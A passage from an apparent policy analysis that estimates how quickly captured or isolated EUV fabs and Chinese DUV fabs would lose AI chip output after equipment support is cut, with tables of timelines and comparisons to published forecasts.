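Since 2025, most forecasts that the machines will fail have come from supporters of a ban, while forecasts that they will keep running have come from its opponents. CSIS is an exception because it predicts damage but presents it as a drawback of a ban. Graphien's 2024 forecast covers only lithography, but it is the most useful guide to timing because it is based on experience with the machines.

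### Ranges for each kind of fab

The next table uses three thresholds, all measured in finished, working AI chips. The first loss is a 10% fall from normal output, and the second threshold is a 50% fall. Useful production ends when output drops below 10% of normal, though a government desperate for chips might still value less than that.

| Fab | First loss | Half lost | Useful AI chip production ends |
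|---|---|---|---|
| Captured EUV fab, remote shutdown succeeds | About 6 weeks, or sooner | About 6 weeks, or sooner | About 6 weeks, or sooner |
| Captured EUV fab, machines left running | At once to 3 months | 2 to 6 months | 3 to 7 months |
| Isolated EUV fab under Taiwanese control | 1 to 4 months | 2 to 9 months | 3 to 10 months |
| Chinese DUV fab under a full allied ban | 2 to 9 months | 7 months to 2 years | 20 months to 4 years, or never |

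These ranges are judgements based on rough calculations, and the true figure could fall outside them. They all count from when support ends and include about six weeks in which the fab finishes wafers that have already passed their critical layers. If fighting cuts the power or damages the fab, output could stop on the first day.

#### EUV fabs

Droplet generators determine how quickly output falls in both EUV cases without a shutdown. With the depot stock estimated earlier, 18 generators for 20 older machines, chip output would fall to half about three months after the cut-off and to a tenth shortly afterwards. If newer generators last three times as long, a depot could provide the same service with about eight. Output would then fall to half after four months and to a tenth after a little more than five.

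The upper figures for a captured fab assume newer generators and three months' stock. For an isolated fab they assume six months' stock, because TSMC could prepare for a blockade and would have no reason to hide or destroy its own parts. The lower figures allow for engineers leaving a captured fab and for an isolated one running short of helium or edge rings. A shortage of etching supplies would also stop wafers that had passed their last EUV layer, so the fab would not get six weeks of normal output from them.

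An occupier could keep useful production going beyond the range in the table by running only a tenth of the captured machines and stripping the rest for parts, but it would lose 90% of output from the start.

The most reasonable single estimate is that a captured fab whose machines are still running would lose half its output in about four months. Bloomberg's sources were therefore broadly right that the machines would stop quickly. Liu's description of the fab as "non-operable" would be fair within a year, but not on the day the occupier arrived unless the remote shutdown worked, the staff disabled the machines or fighting stopped the fab.

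#### Chinese DUV fabs

Suppose that immersion machines limit a Chinese fab's output and that laser chambers, which last 18 months on average, are the only scarce part. Suppose also that the fab's AI dies measure 400 square millimetres, that half of that area tolerates defects, and that defects rise by 0.0075 per square centimetre each month. This is half the rate in the invented fab's middle case, because Chinese firms can supply many etching parts.

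| Chinese fab's supplies | Half lost | Less than a tenth left |
|---|---|---|
| No spare laser chambers, no substitutes | 11 months | 34 months |
| A year's stock of chambers | 21 months | 44 months |
| No spares of two parts that each last 18 months, and no swapping | 7 months | 20 months |

The last row describes a fab that prepared badly, which is unlikely after so much warning. A little over a year is a reasonable central estimate for the loss of half. CNAS's forecast therefore fits the first year fairly well only for a fab with small stocks.

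Output might never fall below a tenth if substitute parts arrived. With one new laser chamber a month, 18 of the 40 machines could keep running indefinitely. UBS expects China to make immersion machines in high volume in two to five years, which overlaps with the period when the fab's ASML machines would be failing. Chinese machines that arrived early in that range could replace ASML's as they failed, but if they arrived late, the fab could spend a year or more producing very few AI chips.

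A forecast for China as a whole would be less severe than one for a single fab. China needs perhaps a tenth of its immersion machines to meet Huawei's target for AI processors, so Beijing could move machines and parts from memory and older chips to SMIC's advanced lines. If it did, McGuire's prediction would be wrong for the country's AI chip output, even if most of its immersion machines eventually stopped. Fouquet's would be right about that output, which is what matters to Beijing, although many Chinese fabs would have lost production to sustain it.
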